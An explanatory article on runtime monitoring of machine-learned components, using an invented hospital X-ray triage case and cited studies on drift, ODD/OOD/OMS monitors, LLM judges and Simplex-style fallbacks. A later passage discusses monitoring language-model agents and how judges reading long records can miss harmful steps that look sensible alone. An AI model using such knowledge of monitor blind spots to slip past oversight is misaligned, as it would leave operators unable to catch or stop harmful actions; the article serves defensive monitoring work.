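# Runtime monitoring of machine-learned components in larger IT systems, and how alarms reach operators, developers and authorities

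## What learned components are, and who has to be warned when they fail

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour its builders fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Examples include spam filters, the fraud checks behind a bank card and the language model inside a chatbot. A spam filter is a mathematical function containing a large set of numbers, which a training program adjusted until the filter's outputs agreed well enough with examples that people had already sorted. An engineer who doubts an output of ordinary code can check it against the written rule, but the closest thing to a rule for a learned component is its training data, which can stop matching real conditions once the component is in service.

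The function is useful only inside something larger. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and use the term ML system (ML for machine learning) for the whole arrangement: one or more models, the data pipelines that feed them, the servers, the application that uses the output, and the people who run it all. The model is commonly a small part of this. They sort the things one can monitor into five layers:

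- Data preparation takes in raw data, checks it and converts it into the form the model expects.
- Inference runs the model on the prepared input and produces an output, such as a score, a label or a paragraph of text.
- Agent orchestration exists only where a language model works through a task in several steps. It covers the planning, the memory and the calls to other software.
- Serving infrastructure is the computers, networks and storage underneath.
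- The application is where the output has its effect, for instance as a blocked payment or a sorted list.

A fault in one layer often shows up in another, so a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the fault lies in the software that runs the model or in a product built around it. Users of Anthropic's language model Claude complained of worse answers in 2025 and again in 2026. According to a company notice that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, one of the 2025 faults came from a new version of the software that runs the model. It degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic went back to the old version. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 complaints to three changes in products built around the model, and states that the inference layer was unaffected.

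### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections develop it. A hospital buys a model that scores chest X-rays by urgency. The radiologists' worklist puts the highest scores at the top, so that somebody looks at a collapsed lung within minutes. One night the manufacturer of one of the hospital's scanners installs a software update that changes the format in which that scanner stores its images. The files still open and look normal to a person, but the data-preparation step now converts them wrongly. The images reach the model darker than anything it was trained on, and it gives them low scores. The radiologists still read every image, but they get to urgent cases from that scanner hours late, and no error message appears anywhere.

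Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 breast X-ray machines in the United Kingdom and found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model of machine. They also describe an earlier study on stored screening images, in which an AI reader began to flag several times as many cases for recall after an update to the image-processing software changed the sharpness of the images by a barely visible amount. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography system, where a trial run at 12 sites revealed a shift in the data and the decision threshold needed recalibration.

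In live use, staff would notice a jump in recalls because they would have to find appointments for all those women. The invented hospital's model errs towards "not urgent", which is harder to notice because a delayed X-ray doesn't create extra work for anyone.

### Silent failure

The people who look after an ordinary online service watch four measurements: latency (the time a request takes), error rate (the share of requests that fail), traffic (the number of requests) and load (how much of the machines' capacity those requests use). These measurements show whether the computation ran. In the invented hospital it did, so all four stay normal on the morning after the update. A badly converted image takes as long to score as a good one, and a low score is a valid answer, so it doesn't count as an error. Traffic depends on how many patients need an X-ray, and load follows traffic.

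A learned component fails silently when the system stays up but gives well-formed answers that are wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, therefore separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is up, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on the experience of the radiology software team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, with 17 of its own algorithms. A technical failure is something like a computer running out of memory. In an algorithmic failure, the code finishes and delivers a result, but the result is useless for diagnosis, and the team depends on a person to notice.

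Some failures in this family are easier to catch than others. At Mayo, someone changed the text label that a scanner attaches to a series of images, and the images stopped reaching the algorithm meant to process them. No computation failed because none started, but the team noticed when the algorithm's weekly count of runs dropped to zero. A count of runs would not reveal the problem at the invented hospital, where every image still gets a score.

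The frequency of silent failures is hard to establish. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents and found that 19 were silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. These cases show that silent failures are not just isolated oddities, but they are a poor guide to how common such failures are. The incidents come from court records, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, which leave out silent failures that nobody discovered. Bajaj also defines the category broadly, and one of the leading examples, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was conventional accounting software.

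Measuring a model's accuracy means comparing its output, *Ŷ*, with the correct answer, *Y*, which engineers call ground truth. A monitor has *Ŷ* and the input, *X*, as soon as the model runs, but *Y* may come much later or not at all. In breast screening the wait can be years, and the study of Google's system used 39 months of follow-up. Sometimes the system's own actions prevent anyone from observing *Y*. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, industry and online retail, describes a shop that recommends one product and so never learns how the customer would have responded to another.

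Radiology has a partial substitute. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, accepts that nobody can compute a model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) in real time, and suggests comparing its output with the radiologist's final report. This would work in the invented hospital, but slowly, because only reports on urgent cases with low scores would expose the fault, and the fault has pushed those cases to the bottom of the pile. A hospital that let software report normal X-rays without a radiologist would lose even that check, which is why *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random sample.

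Retesting the model on a fixed set of questions is another substitute, but it can also miss the fault. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that in 2025 its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

### Signals, alarms and the six stages of monitoring

O'Reilly's *Monitoring and Observability for Models* defines monitoring for ordinary software as providing data about how systems perform, in a form people can store and display. Learned components need more than this, so "monitor" here means a mechanism that observes the component in use and checks whether it is working as intended. Without ground truth, meaning the correct answers, a monitor has to rely on indirect evidence. Much of that evidence concerns drift, a change over time in the data or in what the data mean. *From Tea Leaves to System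 Maps* (2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs, *P(X)*, in the outputs, *P(Ŷ)*, and in the relation between inputs and correct answers, *P(Y | X)*. The first two can be measured without ground truth, but measuring the third directly requires *Y*.

In the invented hospital, a monitor that tracked the average urgency score for each scanner would register a sharp fall overnight, a change in *P(Ŷ)*. That fall is a signal, meaning a measurement or finding that a monitor produces, whether or not anyone needs to act on it. It does not establish that anything is wrong. Perhaps the hospital moved the scanner to an outpatient clinic, where patients are healthier. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that only some shifts in the data harm a model's performance. According to Leest and colleagues, a team cannot tell from the source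 or size of a change whether to intervene. The Mayo team once saw radiologists' interactions with one algorithm's results rise far above the usual range and traced the peak to a single new user who had been clicking on the wrong item in a list.

An alarm is a message to a particular person that calls for a timely response. Many sources use "alert" for the same thing. Several steps lie between the raw signal and the response, and Naveed and colleagues divide the whole process into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond.

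At the hospital, the first stage would be to decide, before anything goes wrong, to track the average score per scanner, use a normal month as the baseline and set how large a fall counts as suspicious. Observation only collects the scores, so a database can hold clear evidence of the fault for weeks without anyone noticing. Detection compares the scores with the baseline. Notification tells a person about the finding, either in a message or through a chart on a dashboard, which helps only those who look at it. In analysis, someone works out that the fall began with the scanner update. The response changes the system, for example by correcting the conversion step.

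Software already does much of the detecting and notifying, but people still do most of the defining and analysing. None of the 94 sources covers monitoring of all five layers, and only eight cover four. Of the 78 that present a tool or method, 45 include no formal evaluation and nine include a test in live production. The later stages have had less attention than the earlier ones. This fits a comment Rao and colleagues heard from one participant at NIST's workshops, that it is unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly.

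The stages also do not have to run in order. The hospital's radiologists could stop trusting the ranking immediately and leave the analysis for the afternoon, though whether they do depends on who gets the message.

### Operators, developers and authorities

The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system and can intervene while it works. In the example, this is the radiologist on duty or the technician who looks after the worklist. An operator can act within seconds or minutes, usually by switching to a fallback, which is a simpler or safer mode that does not use the learned component. Here the fallback is to read the X-rays in order of arrival. Working without the component can be slower. Cook and colleagues report that when one of Mayo's algorithms for outlining blood vessels failed to deliver results, specialists did the work from scratch and the median turnaround rose from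 19 minutes to 44. An operator can work around a broken model but may not be able to repair it.

The developer, the organisation that built the component (the "provider" in EU law), is responsible for repairing it. It needs hours to days to find the cause and then correct the software or return to an earlier version. It can also check whether other customers have the same fault. But it often cannot see the problem, because the images and the delayed patients are in the hospital, which is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Developers may not know how customers use a model unless a deployer monitors it and passes the information on, a gap that Rao and colleagues found in the literature. Even a developer that runs its own service can be slow. Anthropic ended the 56.5-hour fault quickly, but its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced fixes for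 all the known causes only on 12 September, more than two weeks after that fault began. The company's privacy controls had limited which conversations its engineers could examine.

An authority is a public body with the power to receive incident reports and act on them, such as a regulator of medical devices. It takes days to weeks to act, so it can't help the patient whose X-ray is waiting now, but it can help other hospitals. Other hospitals have the same scanner, and some of them run ranking models from other companies, which the update may disrupt just as badly. The developer of the first model has no list of those hospitals and no power to instruct them. An authority can ask the scanner's manufacturer who received the update and warn them all. For some incidents, the law requires a report and sets a deadline. People report few of the adverse events involving medical devices, so voluntary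 reporting is not a reliable way to inform authorities.

These time spans are rules of thumb for how soon each party can do something useful after a warning arrives, but the harm begins with the fault. Bajaj sorts incidents by how long they take to surface: minutes when an alert fires, hours to days when discovery is delayed, and weeks to months when the failure is silent. If the invented hospital learns of its fault from a complaint after six weeks, the radiologist can still switch off the ranking in a minute, but the urgent X-rays taken on that scanner in those six weeks will already have waited their turn in the queue.

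## What a monitor of a learned component can detect

A monitor at the invented hospital could check each X-ray as it arrives, or it could examine a month of scores together. The first kind, a per-input monitor, assesses whether the score for a single case is reliable, early enough to withhold a bad result. The second, a stream monitor, detects changes across many cases but usually can't identify which ones the model got wrong.

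Per-input monitors come in three kinds. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate them by what each one examines:

- An ODD monitor checks rules about operating conditions. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which the builders mean the component to work.
- An OOD (out-of-distribution) monitor compares the input with the training data and rejects inputs that are unlike them.
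- An OMS (out-of-model-scope) monitor looks for signs that this particular model is wrong on this input, whether or not the input looks unusual. It examines the model's output, or the numbers the model computes on the way there.

At the hospital, an ODD monitor could check the scanner's software version against an approved list. An OOD monitor could reject images that are darker than the training images. An OMS monitor would follow what happens inside the model while it scores the image.

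### Rules about operating conditions

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built a monitor for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network on board searches the camera image for people on the landing site. The engineers defined the operational design domain (ODD) as a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera within 10 degrees of straight down, and a position inside a few mapped areas. In flight, the monitor reads the drone's position and subtracts the height of the terrain to get the height above ground. It checks each value against its limits and does not use the camera image. If any value is outside its limits, a safety switch treats the network's output as untrustworthy.

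The team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and checked 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct (its precision), and it found 51% of the mannequins (its recall). Within the operational design domain (ODD), precision was 96% and recall 87%. Several flights deliberately went outside the ODD, with the drone at 80 metres or the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so a service that seldom leaves its ODD would gain less from the monitor.

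Engineers can read such rules and often estimate how well they work. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component intended for cars in Germany. If half of all uses outside the intended conditions happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check detects 49.5% of the total. Builders of detectors that learn what is normal can count false alarms on normal data, but they cannot estimate the share of abnormal cases detected in this way, because nobody has a representative sample of everything abnormal.

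A rule can help only if somebody thinks of it in advance. The hospital's list of approved scanner software versions would stop the badly converted images only if someone had foreseen that the software matters and had arranged for the version number to be sent with each image.

### Comparison with the training data

The same drone carried an OOD monitor, which checks the image itself. For every training image, the software computes four numbers: brightness (the average grey value, from 0 for black to 1 for white), colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels that lie on an edge. The engineers fit a curve to the spread of each number and mark off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%, where the network has seen too few examples to be trusted. In service, the monitor computes the same numbers for each new image. The simplest version rejects the image if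 any of them is in a marked-off region.

The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight to imitate a damaged camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge measure stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in every untaped comparison image. A monitor that tracked only brightness would have missed the tape, though it would probably catch the hospital's dark X-rays, because the faulty conversion changes brightness.

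Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which Torens and colleagues quote, calls for checks on both the range and the distribution of the inputs. The two checks can give different results. For example, the drone with tape on its lens was flying at a permitted height and speed, so it could pass a range check on those values while its camera images failed a distribution check.

### Signs that this model is wrong

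A neural network computes in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. In the last few layers, pictures of the same kind of object tend to produce similar numbers. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor on this regularity:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and save the numbers from one late layer, keeping only the images that the network classified correctly.
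2. Sort these lists of numbers by class. Where a class forms several separate clusters, treat each cluster on its own.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every number in the list. These limits describe a box.
4. In service, let the network classify the new image, then check whether its numbers fall inside one of the boxes for that class. If they don't, reject the answer.

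In a worked example, the layer has only two numbers. For one class, the training images give values from 0 to 0.04 for the first number and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second, and these two ranges form a box. When the network assigns a new image to this class, the monitor accepts the answer if the image's values are 0.03 and 0.35. It rejects the answer if they are 0.20 and 0.35, however confident the network's output looks. The check needs only two comparisons per number for each box, so it adds hardly any delay.

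Henzinger and colleagues designed the boxes to detect kinds of objects the network had not been trained on, which many researchers would call OOD detection. Dario and colleagues class the method as OMS monitoring because it uses the model's internal numbers. When those numbers are unusual, the cause may be a strange image or the model's error on an ordinary one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a study of aircraft landing, uses another definition, under which an input is out of scope if the model's internal representation lacks the features on which the model normally relies. An image can be out of scope in this sense even if it looks valid and the model answers confidently. The model can also answer wrongly when all those features are present, so the two definitions don't cover the same inputs.

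### Why unusual does not mean wrong

The case for OOD monitoring is that a model has learned little beyond what was in its training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detecting OOD inputs is only a stand-in for the real aim, which is to reject wrong answers. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs *x* for which *f(x)* is correct. A perfect monitor would accept every input in that set and reject all others.

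One of their examples uses a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When the researchers double the brightness, accuracy is still 80.4%, because a truck keeps its outline in a brighter picture. When they quadruple it, accuracy drops to 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The network also gets 6.3% of the unaltered images wrong, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor accepts those by design because they are not unusual. Likewise, an ordinary X-ray can show a collapsed lung that the model never learned to tell from a fold of skin.

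The researchers then measured how well a perfect OOD detector would catch the network's errors. They had assembled the unusual images themselves, so they could simulate a detector that always distinguishes unusual images from ordinary ones. They tested it on 27 collections of unusual images, with two networks each. It did best on objects from classes the network didn't know, where every answer is wrong. Even there, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were on ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of familiar ones.

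In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers may be able to test a monitor of correctness just by checking whether it recognises artificially altered data. A monitor could pass that test perfectly and still miss the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors on how well they detect the model's actual mistakes, which is easy on a test set with known answers.

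When developers fit a monitor, the images they use to define "normal" usually include training images that the network misclassified. The network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Simply leaving these out raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

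A monitor that rejects every answer catches every error but makes the component useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes reporting three measures together. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, found by comparing the system with and without it. Residual hazard is the hazard that remains, compared with a system whose learned component never errs. Availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

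Where each answer is simply right or wrong and all errors count equally, the measures become shares of all cases:

- safety gain = wrong answers rejected ÷ all cases
- residual hazard = wrong answers accepted ÷ all cases
- availability cost = correct answers rejected ÷ all cases

Safety gain and residual hazard then add up to the model's error rate.

In practice, errors are rarely equally serious, and a monitor can look good or bad depending on what is counted. In one simulation, a car braked when its network detected a pedestrian ahead, and a monitor stopped the car if the picture lost contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly. Over 53 drives, most with disturbances such as smoke or sun glare, the monitor looked good at catching the network's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. The results were different for accidents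 and driving time. Without the monitor, 15% of the drives ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these, but the availability cost was 0.80 because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive.

False alarms can also make a system less safe. In one test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing spot, and wrongly rejecting a safe spot was dangerous because there might not be another. A monitor's value therefore depends partly on what the system does after a rejection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends evaluating monitors inside the system that will use them.

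### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues added one monitor of each kind to a small network that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing approach. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the limits of a permitted approach path, such as a distance of 3 to 0.08 nautical miles before the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The OOD monitor used the same four image properties as in the drone example, and the OMS monitor used boxes.

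The test set contained 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were new to the network. The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or outlined it too inaccurately. With no monitor, 20.2% of the images were errors. With all three monitors, the residual hazard was 10.5% and the availability cost 31.1%. For every 1,000 images, the results come to:

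| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, and the researchers stress that each kind found errors the others missed. But the monitors rejected 408 images, and only about 24% of those rejections were justified. They caught 97 errors, while rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82. Of the 592 images that passed, 17.7% were still wrong, so a pilot who saw only accepted results would have been little better off than with no monitor.

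Only the OMS monitor's rejections coincided with errors much more often than expected by chance. Some of the ODD monitor's rejections of correct outputs are intentional, since it should reject pictures from outside the approach path even when the network happens to be right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

The OOD monitor had little to detect in clean images, so the researchers altered the same images in five ways (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise), each at three strengths. The OMS monitor had caught more errors on the clean images, but the OOD monitor caught more in 14 of the 15 altered sets. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The OMS monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors, possibly because the noise also disturbs the internal values that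 the monitor reads.

The OOD monitor was successful, but under light noise it rejected nearly every image, even though the network was still right on 68% of them. The researchers accept this because such damage is rare. That is reasonable if a camera fails once a year, but at an airport with frequent fog the system would often be unavailable.

Neither monitor detected frosted blur. At medium strength, the blur raised the network's error rate from 20% to 39%, but the OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as when they were clean. The OMS monitor caught about as few of the errors as the OOD monitor did.

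### Monitors of whole streams

A team that can't tell which answers are wrong may still notice that the answers as a whole have changed. The most common tools for this are measures of drift, which compare recent data with a baseline period. One widely used example is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the values into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

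Here *e* is a bin's share in the baseline, *a* is its share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all bins. Suppose the hospital's model used to mark 90% of X-rays as not urgent and 10% as urgent, and now marks 70% as not urgent and 30% as urgent. The "not urgent" bin contributes (0.7 − 0.9) × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.05. The "urgent" bin contributes (0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.22. The PSI is their sum, about 0.27. The reverse change, from 70/30 to 90/10, gives the same value.

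The formula contains no correct answers, so it can't measure accuracy. Three invented months with 1,000 X-rays each show how far apart the two can be:

| What happened | Marked urgent | Really urgent | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outbreak brings sicker patients, and the model marks them correctly | 300 | 300 | 0.27 | 100% |
| The patients are as before, and the model marks 200 healthy ones as urgent | 300 | 100 | 0.27 | 80% |
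| The patients are as before, and the model marks 100 people as urgent, all of them wrongly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80% |

The PSI is the same for the outbreak and the 200 false markings, although the model made no mistakes during the outbreak. In the last month, the PSI is zero even though the model missed every urgent case.

The result also depends on which cases a team pools. Suppose the hospital has ten equally busy scanners, and after the software update the share of urgent scores from one of them falls from 10% to 1%. The PSI is about 0.22 for that scanner alone but about 0.001 for the whole hospital, where the urgent share falls only from 10% to 9.1%. A monitor would have to compare each scanner's scores with its own past scores to detect the fault.

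Another option is to count how often a per-input monitor rejects an input. Guérin and colleagues note that the rate of OOD inputs over time could reveal a drop in performance. In the runway experiment, this would have worked for noise but not for medium frosted blur, where errors nearly doubled while the rate of OOD rejections stayed flat.

Human labels on a random sample can be used to estimate a model's accuracy. If radiologists re-read 200 X-rays and disagree with the model on 20, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of about four percentage points either way. The margin is much wider for rare cases. If one X-ray in 50 is urgent, the sample contains about four urgent ones, too few to estimate how many the model misses. The hospital can sample more heavily from the score ranges where a miss would do most harm, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall error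 rate.

Business outcomes are another stand-in. A shop can track its sales, a bank can track the payments that customers dispute, and a hospital can track the time between an X-ray and treatment. These figures are close to what the organisation cares about, and it often collects them anyway. But they arrive late and change for many reasons. For example, treatment might slow down because the model is faulty or because nurses are ill.

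### Generated text and models as judges

Many of these methods assume that an answer is a number or one of a few classes. A chatbot can answer the same question correctly in thousands of ways, and a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. Developers can still check some things by rule, such as length, format or forbidden words. To check the content, they often use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the user's request, the answer and a list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. This takes little enough computing power to run on live traffic, but the verdict is only another model's output and can't replace ground truth.

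Judges do well on some narrow tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 37 models with five instruction designs and found that judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, two judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 answers. Their agreement fell to 92.4% for requests with a hidden purpose, which are the requests where a live monitor most needs its judge. Human reviewers also agreed least on these requests.

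Agreement between judges, or between a judge and a person, can look better than it is because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released up to April 2026. On JudgeBench, a test of picking the correct one of two answers, the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with the reference answers 64.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so its kappa is only 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 on the same test.

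Norman and colleagues also report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a test of which chat answer people prefer, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement alone can't explain a gap that large, because with three equally likely verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, so part of the gap probably comes from how the judges handled ties. A team should still ask how an agreement percentage was calculated before relying on it.

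A judge that does well on one test may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench.

A judge model can also give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when the researchers repeated a comparison (a reliability of 0.992). But when they showed each pair of answers in both orders, the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. This bias was mostly small in newer and larger models, and was less than half a percentage point for Claude Opus 4.6. Judges that score one answer at a time avoid position bias, but they can be too generous. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison with human exam graders in which only the largest models came reasonably close to the humans, and they still tended to mark leniently.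 *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) found good overall agreement between people and its judge (a correlation of 0.82), and traced most of the disagreements to leniency or to the judge matching keywords.

Having several judges vote helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%, but if they all fail on the same cases, it is still wrong on 10%. For this reason, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, measures how strongly their errors correlate as well as how accurate they are. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed more closely with human ratings than one large judge did.

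A mediocre judge can be more useful for estimating the share of bad answers in a stream than for deciding whether a single answer is bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge flags 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It flags 40 bad answers and 95 good ones, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. But a team that knows both rates can calculate the true share of bad answers from the 13.5% that were flagged: (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful method that includes both rates in the estimate.

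The correction needs a sample of human labels. The judge is itself a learned component, and the correction fails if the judge's error rates change unnoticed. They can change when users ask new kinds of questions or when the company that hosts the judge updates it, which Norman and colleagues warn sometimes happens without notice.

Agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps, are harder to judge because their mistakes include actions such as deleting a file or paying the wrong invoice. Fixed rules can limit which files and accounts an agent may touch, much as an ODD monitor limits altitude and speed. A judge has to read a long record in which each step may look sensible on its own. Norman and colleagues tested judges on comparing written answers, with the judges' step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible, so their figures don't apply directly to agents.

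False alarms also add up over a long task. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks. Judging only the finished result avoids this, but any harmful step, such as deleting a file or paying an invoice, will already have happened.

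## Where a monitor sits and what it may do by itself

A judge model that reads only the finished record of an agent's work is an informing monitor, which produces a signal and leaves the response to a person. If the judge reads each command before the computer executes it and can block a deletion, it is an acting monitor. Acting monitors reject an output, switch to a fallback or stop the machine without anyone's approval.

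At the invented hospital, a monitor that detects an unusually dark X-ray could send the technician a message. It could also withhold the urgency score and move the X-ray to the top of the worklist. If the monitor is wrong, a radiologist reads one X-ray too early. That is a small loss of availability, so the hospital can leave this step to software. A stream monitor can't single out the wrong scores, so it would have to stop the ranking of all images from the affected scanner. The hospital might want a person to decide that.

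*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends specifying five things for each condition that a monitor checks: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the event. For the dark X-rays, the assumption might be that new images are about as bright as the training images. The monitor would measure the brightness of every image on arrival, compare it with a fixed minimum, and move a rejected image up the list within ten seconds. The technician on duty would resolve the event.

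### Filters and independent checkers

ODD and OOD monitors can sit before the model and withhold any input that fails their check. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of an ODD rule that permits operation only between 10 am and 2 pm.

A filter can sit after the model and check each output before it takes effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies this to cloud computing, where an AI agent proposes changes to the infrastructure and no change goes live until the filter approves it. Approval depends on a judgment about what the change means, so a harmful change can still pass if that judgment is wrong.

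A system can also use several monitors in sequence. Dario and colleagues suggest using an OOD monitor first to remove plainly unusual inputs, then an OMS monitor to make finer decisions about the rest.

Another arrangement puts an independent checker beside the model to do part of the same job by a different method. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on one such design for cars, Perception Simplex, in which a learned model detects obstacles and plans the car's path. A conventional program checks only whether something is in the way, using readings from a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. If the program finds a dangerous obstacle that the model missed, it stops the car.

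Because the program follows fixed geometry, engineers can prove that it always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres, the program is certain to detect a box half a metre high only within 30 metres. A car that needs half a second to start braking and then slows by 6 metres per second every second can stop within that distance from at most about 16 metres per second (58 km/h). At higher speeds, the program can no longer guarantee detection early enough for the car to stop.

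### The Simplex design

Perception Simplex adapts an older idea, the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems and update them during operation. It has a complex controller that performs well but carries no guarantee, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. In outline, it works like this:

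1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts where that action could take the system.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.
5. Once the system has recovered, the decision module can hand control back.

The decision module needs no information about whether the learned controller is right, so it avoids the problem other monitors have with missing ground truth. But somebody has to work out the states from which the simple controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe this region of states. The system switches needlessly if they draw the region too small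 and too late if they draw it too large.

The prediction also has to be fast. Some designs look only one control step ahead, using formulas that engineers prepare in advance. Others calculate the reachable states during operation, within the available computing time, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes. According to the same paper, the simple controller doesn't have to match the complex one's abilities. A delivery drone's fallback, for example, might only be able to land.

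A similar rule would work for a hospital worklist, though it would use a clock instead of equations of motion. The software could move any X-ray that has waited 20 minutes to the top, whatever score the model gave it. If the model was wrong about a collapsed lung, the patient still wouldn't wait for hours, as long as the radiologists read X-rays about as fast as they arrive.

### The timing condition

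A response prevents harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The clock starts when the fault begins to endanger someone, and the time to act runs until the danger is over.

Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung can wait 30 minutes before the delay does harm. The brightness check takes 10 seconds, and the technician needs 10 minutes to notice the message and judge it. Switching the worklist to arrival order takes one minute, and a radiologist reaches the X-ray 10 minutes later. The total is about 21 minutes, so there is time for a person to make the decision. If the technician reads messages only in the morning, the software has to respond to a fault at night by itself, so it should move the X-ray and then inform the technician.

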